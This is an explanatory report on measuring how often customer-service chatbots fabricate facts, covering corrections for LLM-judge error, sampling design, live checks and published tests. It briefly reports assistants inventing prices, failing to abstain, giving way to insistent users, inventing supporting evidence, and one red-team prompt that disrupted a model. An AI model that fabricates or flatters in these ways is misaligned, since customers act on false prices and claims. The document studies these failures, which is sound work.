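Suppose the judge, pplx, flags 5.2% of 10,000 answers. Staff label a random sample of 250 of the 10,000 and find fabrications in 8, while the judge flagged 13 of the same 250. The judge's rate on the sample is too high by (13 − 8)/250 = 2 percentage points, so the estimated true rate across all 10,000 answers is 5.2% − 2% = 3.2%.

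A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight that depends on how closely its verdicts follow the human labels. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to about zero and the estimate rests almost entirely on the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that for yes-or-no verdicts no standard method beats PPI++ with the best weight. Their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues give these margins for a true rate of 3%, with 250 random human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts.

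| Method | gpt-6-sol | pplx |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | ±2.1 points | ±2.1 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.6 | ±3.7 |
| PPI | ±5.7 | ±2.5 |
| PPI++ | ±2.1 | ±1.8 |

The gains over people alone are small. Arawjo measures them as an *effective sample size*:

labels / [1 − ρ²(1 − labels/answers)],

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. At a 3% rate, ρ² is 0.25 for pplx, which makes 250 labels worth about 332. For gpt-6-sol it is 0.06, and the 250 labels are worth about 265. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. Youden's J rates the two judges as equals, so a shop measuring a rare fault needs to look at ρ² too, or at the false-alarm rate alone.

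Chen and colleagues found a larger gap between methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where judges were much less accurate and each calibration set had only 40 to 50 labels. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, while the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, nearly the full range from 0% to 100%.

PPI has a stricter requirement, which is that the calibration set must have the same share of fabrications as the answers being measured. If the shop used its 200 sound and 50 fabricated answers with plain PPI, pplx's 5.2% would become 8.9%. PPI++ is the better choice when the calibration set is a random sample of real conversations, but the shop has to use Rogan-Gladen if it has added answers from probes.

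Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels and does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. Even 30 is far too few for a rare fault. If a chatbot fabricates facts in 3% of its answers, a random sample of 30 answers has a 40% chance of containing no fabrications.

The shop can do better by using the judge's verdicts to choose which answers people read. Suppose pplx flags 52 of 1,000 answers. The staff read all 52, as they would want to anyway, and a random 200 of the other 948. They then add the number of flagged answers that contain fabrications to an estimate of the number the judge missed. If 21 of the flagged answers and 2 of the 200 unflagged ones contain fabrications, the total is 21 + 2 × 948/200 ≈ 30, or 3%. The margin is about ±1.6 points with 252 labels, and a simple random sample would need about 450 to match it. Surveyors have long used this kind of two-stage sampling, and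 it doesn't require knowing m or f.

### Comparing two chatbots

The owner may want to know whether a new version of the chatbot invents less than the old one. Labelling answers from only one version and using its m and f for both would halve the work. The false-alarm rate then cancels, and the estimated difference is simply

(difference in flagged shares) / J.

If the judge treats the two versions differently, dividing by J magnifies the error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% correctly, 4.8 points more than Qwen 2.5 7B at 71.8%. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct answer.

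| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels used for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The judge had approved 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction applied Qwen's error rates to Gemma, so it counted correct answers the judge had rejected as Gemma's mistakes. Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but J was only 0.09 for Gemma, which made the Rogan-Gladen interval useless. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the gap between them.

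Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. In biology, the difference was clearly not zero. In maths, the interval for the difference included zero, yet sharing the labels still gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points when the two models were nearly equal. Shared labels can therefore produce a misleading comparison even when the interval includes zero.

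An ordinary update could cause this problem for the hire shop. If the new version writes longer answers and the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 3.2% to 5.2%, an unchanged invention rate of 3% will appear to have doubled. A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example by Arawjo, scores from a judge biased toward long text showed no benefit from an instruction to write plainly (a difference of −0.08 on a 25-point scale). Correcting the estimate with 15 human labels for each version gave +1.43 (interval 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true gain of 1.5. The judge's scores had agreed closely with the human scores overall, so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem.

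### What a clean set of probes shows

False-premise probes raise a simpler problem, because the staff can read a few hundred short replies themselves and leave the judge out of it. If the chatbot fails none of n independent probes, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

or roughly 3/n. Sixty clean probes allow a failure rate of up to 5%, and 300 allow 1%. One failure in 300 raises the limit to 1.6%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves that the general version of this limit, known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, holds for any number of failures.

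If a judge grades the probes, the upper limit on the chatbot's failure rate has to be higher. A judge that misses 31.5% of failures could find none in 300 probes even if the chatbot fails 1.45% of the time. The limit also applies only to questions like the probes, not to ordinary conversations.

### Repeats and near-copies

The 3/n rule assumes the probes are independent. If the tester writes 30 false premises and words each one ten ways, the 300 questions contain much less information than 300 different premises would. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adjusts for this with the same formula that Kohli used to count independent judges. If the results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 probes count as about 55 independent ones, and finding no failures puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 5% instead of 1%.

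Repeating a probe causes the same problem. The paper's example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts once, the 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and reported only how many prompts had failed. The published figures therefore don't show what share of responses were harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses. One prompt disrupted the model in about half of its samples.

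*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, analysed 8,830 responses as though they were independent, although they came from only 350 repeated prompts. The correlation within a prompt was low, at 0.171, but with about 25 responses to each prompt, the 8,830 responses were worth only about 1,716 independent ones. The paper notes that its published intervals were therefore 2.3 times too narrow.

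Asking the same judge repeatedly adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model gave as much information as one to two independent ratings. For the model with the most repetitive ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

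If the tester runs each premise five times, the share of failures for that premise should count as a single result. Replies within a real conversation are also related, because a chatbot that has invented a fact in one reply will probably repeat it in the next. The easiest solution is to pick conversations at random and take one answer from each.

### What to put in the report

Arawjo and Fiedler provide reporting checklists. Arawjo asks for the judge's exact version and prompt, how the evaluator chose the answers and recruited the human labellers, how well the labellers agreed with one another and with the judge, and the effective sample size. Fiedler adds the judge's two error rates with their uncertainty, the name of the correction, whether compared models shared a calibration set, and which sources of chance variation the interval covers. When J is low or differs between models, Fiedler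 advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method that gives the most favourable number.

The hire shop's version could be short:

> We took one answer from each of the chatbot's 10,000 conversations over the summer and chose 250 of these answers at random. Two employees checked them against the price list for the day of the conversation, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 243, and the owner settled the other seven. Eight answers contained a fabricated fact. The judge (pplx, prompt version 3, tuned on other answers) missed three of them and wrongly flagged eight of the other 242. It flagged 5.2% of all 10,000 answers. Correcting this rate with PPI++, we estimate that 3.2% of answers contained a fabricated fact, with a 95% interval from 1.7% to 5.8%. The interval accounts for random variation in which answers we labelled and judged, but not for mistakes by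 the staff. The chatbot also passed all 60 false-premise probes, each with a different premise and graded by hand, but it could still fail up to 5% of questions like these.

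## Checking live conversations

An estimate such as 3.2% comes too late for customers who have already acted on an invented price. The hire shop can also check earlier, either before it releases a new version of the chatbot or before a customer sees an answer.

| When the check runs | Delay for the customer | Cost | Errors that still reach customers | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | None | A few hundred test conversations per change | Any that no test provoked | Hold back the release |
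| Before each answer is sent | Under a second to most of a minute | One check for every answer | Those the check misses | Block, rewrite or hand over to a person |
| Afterwards, on a sample | None | One check for each sampled conversation | All of them | Contact the customer and repair the chatbot |

### Before release

The delivery company DoorDash used to test changes to its support chatbot on about 1% of users and read the transcripts. *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) describes the simulated conversations that replaced this process. One model turns each old transcript into a scenario with a customer's story and temperament, and another plays the customer. Stand-in software supplies the order data, so the tests don't issue real refunds.

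In one test, the chatbot escalated 46% of 302 simulated conversations and 44% of 175 live ones, passing the customer to a person. The simulated conversations took five minutes, while the live ones took seven hours to collect. Gong and Bamba treat the similar rates as evidence that the simulation is realistic. With so few conversations, though, the true difference could be anywhere from about −7 to +11 percentage points, and similar escalation rates don't imply that the chatbot fabricates facts at a similar rate in both settings. Old transcripts also contain no questions about newly launched services.

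Simulation is still a quick way to test fixes. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, found that DoorDash's chatbot misread data and suggested non-existent policies when its input was full of raw logs. They tested dozens of ways to summarise the logs and reduced hallucinations in simulation by 90%. They report that the improvement carried over to live conversations but don't give the live rates.

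### Before each answer is sent

*Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild* (Zimmerman, Tredup et al., 2024) presents RAGHalu, an early detector for customer service. It uses two small classifiers. The first filters out sentences with nothing to check, such as "We can look into that for you." The second compares each remaining sentence with the help articles that the chatbot retrieved.

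The researchers tested RAGHalu on about 50 past conversations from each of four companies: a bank, a credit union, a broadband provider and a cryptocurrency software firm. Its average F1 score for catching unsupported sentences was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GPT-3.5 with a single prompt. But 62% of the checkable sentences in this collection were unsupported, partly because the researchers had other models write extra answers for variety. F1 depends on how common the errors are, so it would be much lower for a chatbot that rarely invents anything. The paper reports no results from live use.

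RAGHalu's price advantage has also disappeared. Zimmerman and colleagues estimated that it would save a company with two million conversations a month about $105,000 a year compared with GPT-3.5. RAGHalu cost about $0.08 per 1,000 checks, while pplx, the cheapest decision model, now costs $0.03 per 1,000 and is about as fast.

The delay depends on how the operator arranges the checks. *SentGuard* (2026), which describes a safety filter rather than a fact-checker, gives formulas that work for both. Suppose the model takes T seconds to write an answer of M sentences, and each check takes D seconds. Checking the whole answer at the end takes T + D seconds in total. Pausing to check after every sentence takes T + MD. The operator can also have the model write the next sentence during each check, which takes

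T + (M − 1)Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − T/M).

For an answer of four equal sentences that takes two seconds to write, the times are:

| Method | 0.4-second check: first words / full answer | 7-second check: first words / full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer | 2.4 s / 2.4 s | 9 s / 9 s |
| Pause after each sentence | 0.9 s / 3.6 s | 7.5 s / 30 s |
| Check while writing the next sentence | 0.9 s / 2.4 s | 7.5 s / 28.5 s |

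RAGHalu takes about 0.4 seconds per check. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, a ready-made check that searches a company's documents for support, took a median of 7 seconds with its default model, and one request in twenty took more than 43 seconds.

Checking sentence by sentence works well with a fast detector, but it can't show whether a reply ever corrects a false premise, because the correction might come in the last sentence.

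Suppliers also let operators show the text immediately and check it in the background. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that users may see bad content before the scan finishes, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* gives a similar warning. A customer can read "£25 a day" in well under a second, so background checking gives little protection against an invented price.

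DoorDash reduced the delay by running a quick similarity check first. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot for the company's delivery workers. If an answer closely resembles the relevant help article, the system sends it immediately. Only the other answers go to a judge model. The company credits this system with a 90% reduction in hallucinations, but doesn't report the original rate or how it measured the reduction.

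Resemblance is a poor test for prices because a sentence with the wrong price, such as "The e-bike costs £53 a day", looks almost identical to the correct one and might never reach the judge. Code can compare prices with the list in almost no time, so the hire shop should have it check every price before sending an answer and leave most descriptive claims to a later check.

The default settings of built-in checks can also cause problems. If OpenAI's judge returns garbled output, the software records the answer as not flagged, so a broken judge can make a chatbot appear to fabricate nothing. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two versions of its check. The default version, Classic, marks answers down for conversational phrasing and does not support chatbots.

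### What to do with a flagged answer

Blocking flagged answers is the simplest response, but every false alarm then leaves a customer without an answer. OpenAI tested its check on 150 unsupported statements and 150 sound ones. When the default model caught 95% of the unsupported statements, 79% of its flags were correct, so it also flagged about a quarter of the sound statements. If it did equally well on a chatbot that invents something in 3% of its answers, it would block about 29 bad answers and 246 good ones in every 1,000.

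The shop should therefore block an answer automatically only when the evidence is clear, such as when code finds that the answer gives a price of £25 but the price list says £35. It can then send the listed price instead. Biswas and Vernier explain in *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge* that the monitoring company Datadog lets its customers flag contradictions separately from claims that lack support. The shop could block contradictions and save unsupported descriptions for a person to read later.

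A refusal should also offer the customer a next step. *Carolina Guide* (2026), which describes a university policy assistant, reports that strict rules often leave users without help when a legitimate question contains a forbidden term. The assistant corrects answers with minor violations and rejects those with major ones. It can also suggest related questions instead of refusing outright, though its developers have not yet tested this with users.

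Having a model rewrite the answer is more helpful, but the new version needs another check. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs for a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on their legal rights. The plain version averaged 0.82 flagged errors per reply, and a version in which a second model edited each draft averaged 0.45. But the share of conversations with at least one error fell only from 60% to 57%. The test was small and relied on the researchers' own detector, but it suggests that rewriting alone won't make a chatbot safe.

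DoorDash often hands doubtful cases to a human agent instead of having the chatbot try again, since there are relatively few such cases. A small shop with no staff available at night could have its chatbot show the price list and offer a call in the morning.

### Checking afterwards

A later check doesn't delay the chatbot's replies, so it can use a slower judge and read the whole conversation, but by then the customer has seen the mistake. If the chatbot promised 20% off an e-bike for Saturday, someone should phone the customer before then, which is possible only if the customer left a name and number. Honouring the promise would cost the shop £7, which is probably better than arguing with the customer at the counter.

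HalluDetect, the detector that Anaokar and colleagues used in their comparison, is better suited to this kind of audit than to checking answers before the chatbot sends them. It summarises the conversation so far, retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot did, and lists statements that may be unsupported. It then scores the severity of each one from 1 to 5 and drops those below 4. In one example, an unsupported phone number scored 5 and a polite offer of further help scored 1.

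The researchers tested HalluDetect on 115 conversations between legal experts and the plain chatbot. The conversations averaged about seven turns and four fabrications each. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, HalluDetect caught 94% of the fabrications, and 54% of its flags were correct. Two existing detectors caught slightly more, but only 28% and 31% of their flags were correct, because they often flagged suggestions, questions and common sense. The 94% figure may be somewhat inflated, since the reviewers worked from the detectors' output and added any missing fabrications they noticed.

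Even with the severity filter, nearly half of the flags were wrong in a set full of fabrications. That proportion would probably be higher with a chatbot that fabricates less, and staff who keep opening false alarms may start dismissing flags without reading them. If there are too many flags to read, the shop should review all those about money or safety and a random selection of the rest.

The method used about 2.5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the chatbot. That makes it affordable to check a sample of conversations, but expensive to check every conversation at a large company.

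### A weekly routine

For every answer, the software should first save the conversation, the retrieved passages, the tool results, the price list in force, and the versions of the model and prompt. Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge*, another built-in check, can only run on records that include the retrieval step. If nobody saved the passages, a new search may return different ones, and the reviewer would then be checking the answer against text the chatbot never received.

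The saved price list matters even when the check runs only a few hours later, because a price may have changed in between. A sudden rise in flags just after a price change is a good reason to check the evidence before attributing the flags to chatbot errors.

Next, the shop chooses which conversations to judge. In an example from MLflow's *Production Tracing and Monitoring*, the judge model checks a random 10%. The shop should add extra conversations about prices, discounts and eligibility, where mistakes cost the most. To find them, it has to search the chatbot's replies as well as the customer's questions, because a chatbot may offer a discount that the customer didn't ask about.

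These extra conversations distort the overall rate unless the shop reweights the results. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 conversations are risky in this sense. Staff read 200 of them and find fabrications in 20, then read 100 of the other 8,000 and find one. The combined figure is 21/300 = 7%, but risky conversations make up two-thirds of the sample and only a fifth of the traffic. The correct estimate is

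0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%.

The margin of error is about ±1.8 points, and over three-quarters of the variance comes from the 100 ordinary conversations. Sampling even fewer of those to make room for risky ones would make the estimate much less precise. If a judge model reads the conversations, the shop should correct for the model's errors in each group separately.

People need to read some of the answers the judge passed as well as those it flagged. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trains a judge for customer service. Staff check every answer the judge flags, and the false alarms become training examples. Other models check the answers it passes, and the researchers discard any on which the models disagree. This is an efficient way to collect training data, but it would be a poor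 way to monitor a chatbot, because no person would see a fabrication that all the models missed. In a separate test against human labels, the finished judge was right about hallucinations 82.6% of the time.

Each confirmed fabrication should become a new probe. If the chatbot invented a student discount, the tester can ask "Do I need my student card to get the discount?" and add a control question about a real price. DoorDash adds newly found problems to a set of tests that runs whenever someone edits a prompt, and a failed test blocks the edit.

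The shop should rerun its probes after any change to the model, the prompt or the catalogue, even one that looks trivial. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes the routine for Dropbox's workplace assistant, Dash. Every proposed change triggers about 150 test questions, with results in under ten minutes. The team was surprised by how many faults came from edits to prompts rather than new models. After release, Dropbox keeps scoring a sample of live answers and can return to the previous version if quality drops.

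### Fabrications that build up over several turns

Suppose a customer asks whether an e-bike is available on Saturday, and the chatbot's reply includes an invented 20% discount for weekend hires. Three questions later, the customer asks for the total with a child seat. The listed total is £40, but the chatbot answers "£32". A judge model that accepts the whole conversation as evidence may approve £32 because it matches the invented discount.

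A judge that ignores the conversation can flag correct details as fabricated. HalluDetect once flagged an email address that the user had supplied earlier in the chat. The judge's instructions should therefore let the customer's messages count as evidence for details about the customer, such as an address or a date, but not for the shop's prices. The chatbot's own earlier statements shouldn't count as evidence for anything.

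Current models have difficulty checking long records. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into records of agents working on multi-step tasks, then had 14 models judge whether each record contained an error. The best score was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese. Always answering "uncertain" would have scored 50%. Natural errors may be easier or harder to find than inserted ones, and these records differ from shop conversations. Even so, a person should read some long conversations in full and note where each fabrication first appears.

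The tester can then ask the final question alone and also replay the conversation from that point. A chatbot that correctly answers £40 in a new conversation may answer £32 after mentioning a discount.

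## What tests of real assistants have found

In published tests of assistants, failure rates range from about 3% to 98%, and much of that spread comes from what each tester counted as a failure. Some counted false statements, others counted statements that the evidence didn't support, and several counted any answer to a question the assistant should have declined.

### Three products and eighteen missing answers

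In August 2026 Do Rosario and colleagues tested three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's own documents, sold by OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. They loaded the same 1,000 web documents into each product and asked 1,000 short factual questions three times each. Each document should have contained the answer to one question, but 18 did not. The researchers kept those 18 unanswerable questions and called them *canaries*.

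The products were correct on 97% to 98% of the questions they answered, but their results on the canaries differed sharply. The last row of the table shows refusals on the other 982 questions, calculated from the published totals.

| | CustomGPT.ai | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary trials answered, of 54 | 9 (16.7%) | 12 (22.2%) | 53 (98.1%) |
| Of these, correct | 6 | 6 | 33 |
| Of these, wrong | 3 | 6 | 20 |
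| Answerable questions declined | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |

The canary rate measures failure to abstain. Every answer it counts is also unsupported by the documents, but many were true, including 33 of the 53 from Google's product. The questions were about public matters, so the models remembered the facts from training. At a hire shop, whose prices the model wouldn't know, answering instead of abstaining would presumably produce mostly false answers. Although they didn't test private documents, Do Rosario and colleagues also expect this.

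Eighteen questions is a small sample, and asking each one three times adds little information. Counted by question, CustomGPT.ai's product answered three canaries and OpenAI's answered four, which is not a meaningful difference. A product that answered none of the 18 could still have a true answer rate of up to 15%. But the gap between Google's product and the other two is far too large to be due to chance.

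The cause of the gap is harder to determine because the products used different models and received different instructions. Google's product ran on Gemini 3 Flash with minimal reasoning, OpenAI's on GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, and CustomGPT.ai's on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers told the OpenAI and Google products to rely on the documents and gave them wording for declining to answer. CustomGPT.ai's product doesn't accept an instruction with each question, so it never received that wording, which the researchers noticed only after the test. It still declined most often, while Google's product almost never declined despite its instructions.

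The search software may explain part of the difference between the products. Of the 289 times that CustomGPT.ai's product declined an answerable question, 258 followed a search that returned no sources. Google's search returned passages for nearly every question, whether or not they contained the answer, and the model answered from whatever passages it received. Excluding the canaries, nearly all the wrong answers from both products also came with sources. A citation shows that the search found something, but it doesn't show that the source contains the answer.

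All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product had the lowest canary rate. They disclose this and have published their logs, and OpenAI's product came first on their penalty score. CustomGPT.ai's product also declined about five times as many answerable questions as OpenAI's did, without gaining a clear advantage on the canaries.

### Asking what something costs

BeSeenByAI, a company that helps websites get cited by AI systems, ran a simpler test on assistants that the public uses. According to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026), the company picked 136 websites that showed no prices anywhere. It asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search switched on, how much each brand cost. About 78.5% of the replies stated a price. For a control group of 50 pages that did show a price, 96.7% of replies stated one.

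The test doesn't show that the assistants invented 78.5% of the prices, because they could search the whole web. About a third of their answers didn't cite the brand's own site at all, and review and comparison sites such as G2 and Capterra supplied roughly a quarter of the outside citations. A review site may list a price that the company reveals only on a sales call, or it may list last year's price.

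PPC Land describes a June 2026 experiment by David Kaufman, the founder of Siteline, in which a simulated Claude agent researched the prices of 100 business software products. The agent ran into access errors in nearly a third of its runs, and in many of those it took the price from a third-party blog.

Every price in the first group is unsupported if only the vendor's own site counts as a source, but many are supported if a review site also counts, and some may be right. BeSeenByAI most directly measured how rarely the assistants decline to give a price when the vendor hasn't published one.

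The company also looked at disagreements. Where the answers could be compared, the assistants gave different figures for 39.2% of the sites, and the researchers checked all 38 of these conflicts by hand:

| What lay behind the conflict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| A wrong number for the right company | 10 |
| A different business with the same name | 6 |
| Effectively the same figure | 4 |
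| An error in the researchers' own data | 1 |

An assistant made a plain mistake in 16 of the 38 conflicts. If those 38 conflicts are 39.2% of the sites compared, there were about 97 sites, and roughly one in six had a mistake. The true share could be higher, because three assistants that copy the same outdated review will agree, so their mistake won't appear as a conflict. But a wrong number copied from a review isn't a fabricated fact in the sense used here, and the hand check didn't separate copied numbers from invented ones.

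The test was a single run, and BeSeenByAI sells a remedy for the problem it reports. Its co-founder told The News International that brands, rather than AI companies, should fix the problem. The control group is the best part of the design, and it shows that removing the price lowered the share of answers with a price by only 18 percentage points.

A different design compares each answer with the seller's own page. On 1 December 2026, AIBuilder Marketplace's *8 of 17 AI answers quoted a price we could not find* (2026) checked ChatGPT's answers about the cost of 20 business tools against pricing pages captured that morning. Only 17 of the tools had a usable page. In eight answers, every amount was on the page. In another eight, at least one wasn't, and in the last, the amounts matched only in another currency. The report does not call the missing amounts errors, since an amount can come from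 a help article, from another region's prices, or from dividing an annual price by twelve. The test therefore measures how often ChatGPT gives prices that one particular page doesn't support. With only 17 answers, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 69%.

The most relevant figure on false statements comes from a Product.ai study, which The News International also reports. Of 913 price answers that could be checked, 85% matched the current listed price. The median error among the wrong answers was $300, so the products were probably expensive.

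These studies disagree on where assistants get their prices. Growth Unhinged, working with a researcher at the marketing platform Profound, analysed 7,600 answers about the pricing of 100 private cloud companies and found that the companies' own pricing pages were rarely the main source. In AIBuilder Marketplace's *Who do AI engines cite for software pricing?* (2026), 62 of the 73 citations in 20 ChatGPT answers pointed to the vendor's own site. Both findings can be right, because the first is about the page an answer mainly relied on, while the second counts links to any page on the vendor's site, and the studies cover different companies and assistants. Profound also has a commercial interest, as its customers pay to find out what AI systems tell people about them.

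For *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time*, the marketing firm Seer Interactive asked six AI platforms about itself. On average, they declined 31% of the prompts and gave incorrect information on 3%. When they answered, they were right 95.9% of the time. Most of the prompts they declined asked for a comparison, and they declined 80% of such prompts. A firm knows the truth about itself better than any outside tester does, and the hire shop has the same advantage. But the test covered only one company, which also graded the answers.

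### False premises with the documents to hand

These price questions don't test whether an assistant corrects a customer's mistake, but *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) did, using 1,000 questions that software built from Wikipedia articles. In 200 of them, the software changed a detail such as a surname, date or country to create a false premise. Eight models answered every question twice, first from memory and then with five retrieved documents. The prompt encouraged them to reply "I don't know" or "False premise question" where appropriate.

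The table gives the share of correct answers for six of the models. The columns for true premises are averages of the published scores for English and foreign-language sources, weighted by the number of questions.

| Model | True premise, memory | True premise, documents | False premise, memory | False premise, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 83% | 24% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 80% | 8% | 35% |
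| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 81% | 1% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11% | 79% | 10% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 77% | 39.5% | 22.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 72% | 31% | 20.5% |

When the models were given documents, the gap between their results became small on ordinary questions but stayed large on questions with false premises. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini differed by about three points on ordinary questions and by 49 on false-premise questions.

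Documents even made some models worse at spotting false premises. GPT-4.1 mini caught 10% of them from memory and 1.5% with documents. Do and colleagues suggest that retrieved text makes a model more likely to answer. GPT-4.1 mini caught just 6% with documents even when they counted only false premises that it had already caught from memory and for which the search had found the right documents. That figure rests on few questions, but it fits the general pattern. A document about the real event contains a name or date that looks like the answer, and the model gives it without pointing out that the question had a detail wrong.

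Do and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout tended to label any question as having a false premise, which makes them look good when they answer from memory. True-premise controls exist to catch this fault.

The strict grading makes the low scores look worse than they are. An answer fails if it doesn't identify the false premise, so "I don't know" fails just as a made-up answer does. A harmless reply can fail too. If a customer asks what three days on the e-bike cost at £18 a day, a chatbot might look up the right price and answer "£105" without mentioning the £18. The total would surprise the customer but not mislead them. Some of the changed details were also very small, such as an event placed a few months too early, and a helpful person might answer without mentioning the error.

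The same test included cases roughly equivalent to the canaries, in which the search failed to find all the documents a question needed. In these cases, GPT-4.1 mini gave a wrong answer 35% of the time and declined to answer 26% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong answer 18% of the time and declined 52% of the time. Two of the models declined less often when given more documents, so they gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. A shop that gives its model more passages to make up for a weak search should therefore rerun its unanswerable questions.

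Do and colleagues ran each model once, on short questions, and the models are now more than a year old. Annotators judged 94.5% of a sample of 200 questions to be sound, so flawed questions are unlikely to explain much of the result.

### Does reasoning help?

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini write out their reasoning before they answer, and the two GPT-4.1 models don't. The models also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Science tested the same models with reasoning on and with it off, or nearly off, in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They worded each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge at the five levels of presupposition described earlier, from a neutral question to a demand for a report that confirms the claim. The models answered from memory.

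With reasoning on, overall accuracy rose by 2 to 11 percentage points. The models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, averaged over the five levels. These failures include replies that took no side.

| Model and reasoning | False claim rejected: neutral / demand | True claim accepted: neutral / demand |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, off | 83% / 45% | 80% / 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, on | 84% / 59% | 80% / 91% |
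| GPT-5 Mini, minimal | 79% / 54% | 67% / 81% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium | 79% / 63% | 69% / 75% |
| Qwen 3 8B, off | 75% / 37% | 63% / 89% |
| Qwen 3 8B, on | 80% / 55% | 58% / 82% |

For these models, reasoning made little difference when the question was neutral and helped more when the user insisted. Part of that gain came from rejecting more claims in general, whether true or false. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 8B rejected more false claims but also accepted fewer true ones at both levels. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which isn't in the table, improved on both kinds of claim, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

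The wording of the request mattered more than reasoning did. Changing a neutral question to a demand lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on false claims by 25 points, even with reasoning on. The researchers also read 240 replies, from two of the models, that supported a false claim. About 12% contained outright invented evidence, almost always because the user had asked for an article or report.

The judge in this study was GPT-OSS 20B, which was also one of the models under test. It agreed well with three human annotators on 397 replies (an F1 score of 0.93). A second judge, Qwen 3 8B, largely agreed with it but was also under test. The researchers ran the commercial models in December 2025 and January 2026, and suppliers have since replaced them with stronger ones, so the absolute rates may well have fallen.

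### Guessing from memory

More recent figures measure something narrower, how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and looks at those a model fails to answer correctly. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of these that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. In late October it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

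A model can have a high rate and still know a lot. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on the same test. The rate is a share of only the questions that the model got wrong or declined, so a high rate doesn't always mean many false statements. For example, a model that knows 80 answers in 100 and guesses wrong on 60% of the rest makes 12 false statements, the same number as a model that knows 40 and guesses wrong on 20% of the rest.

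These rates measure how models answer from memory, and the canary study suggests that they are a poor guide to how models answer from a company's own data. Do Rosario and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 without documents. It got 28.6% of the questions right and declined 16%, so it guessed on about 78% of those it couldn't answer correctly. OpenAI's product, which used the same model with documents and an instruction to decline, answered only 22% of the canaries. The difference is large, although the two tests used different questions and instructions.

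### Which differences are real

| Test | What the assistant could use | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries (Do Rosario and colleagues) | Uploaded documents | Not abstaining, even if the answer was true | 17% to 98% |
| BeSeenByAI's price test | The web | Stating a price that the seller hadn't published | 78.5% |
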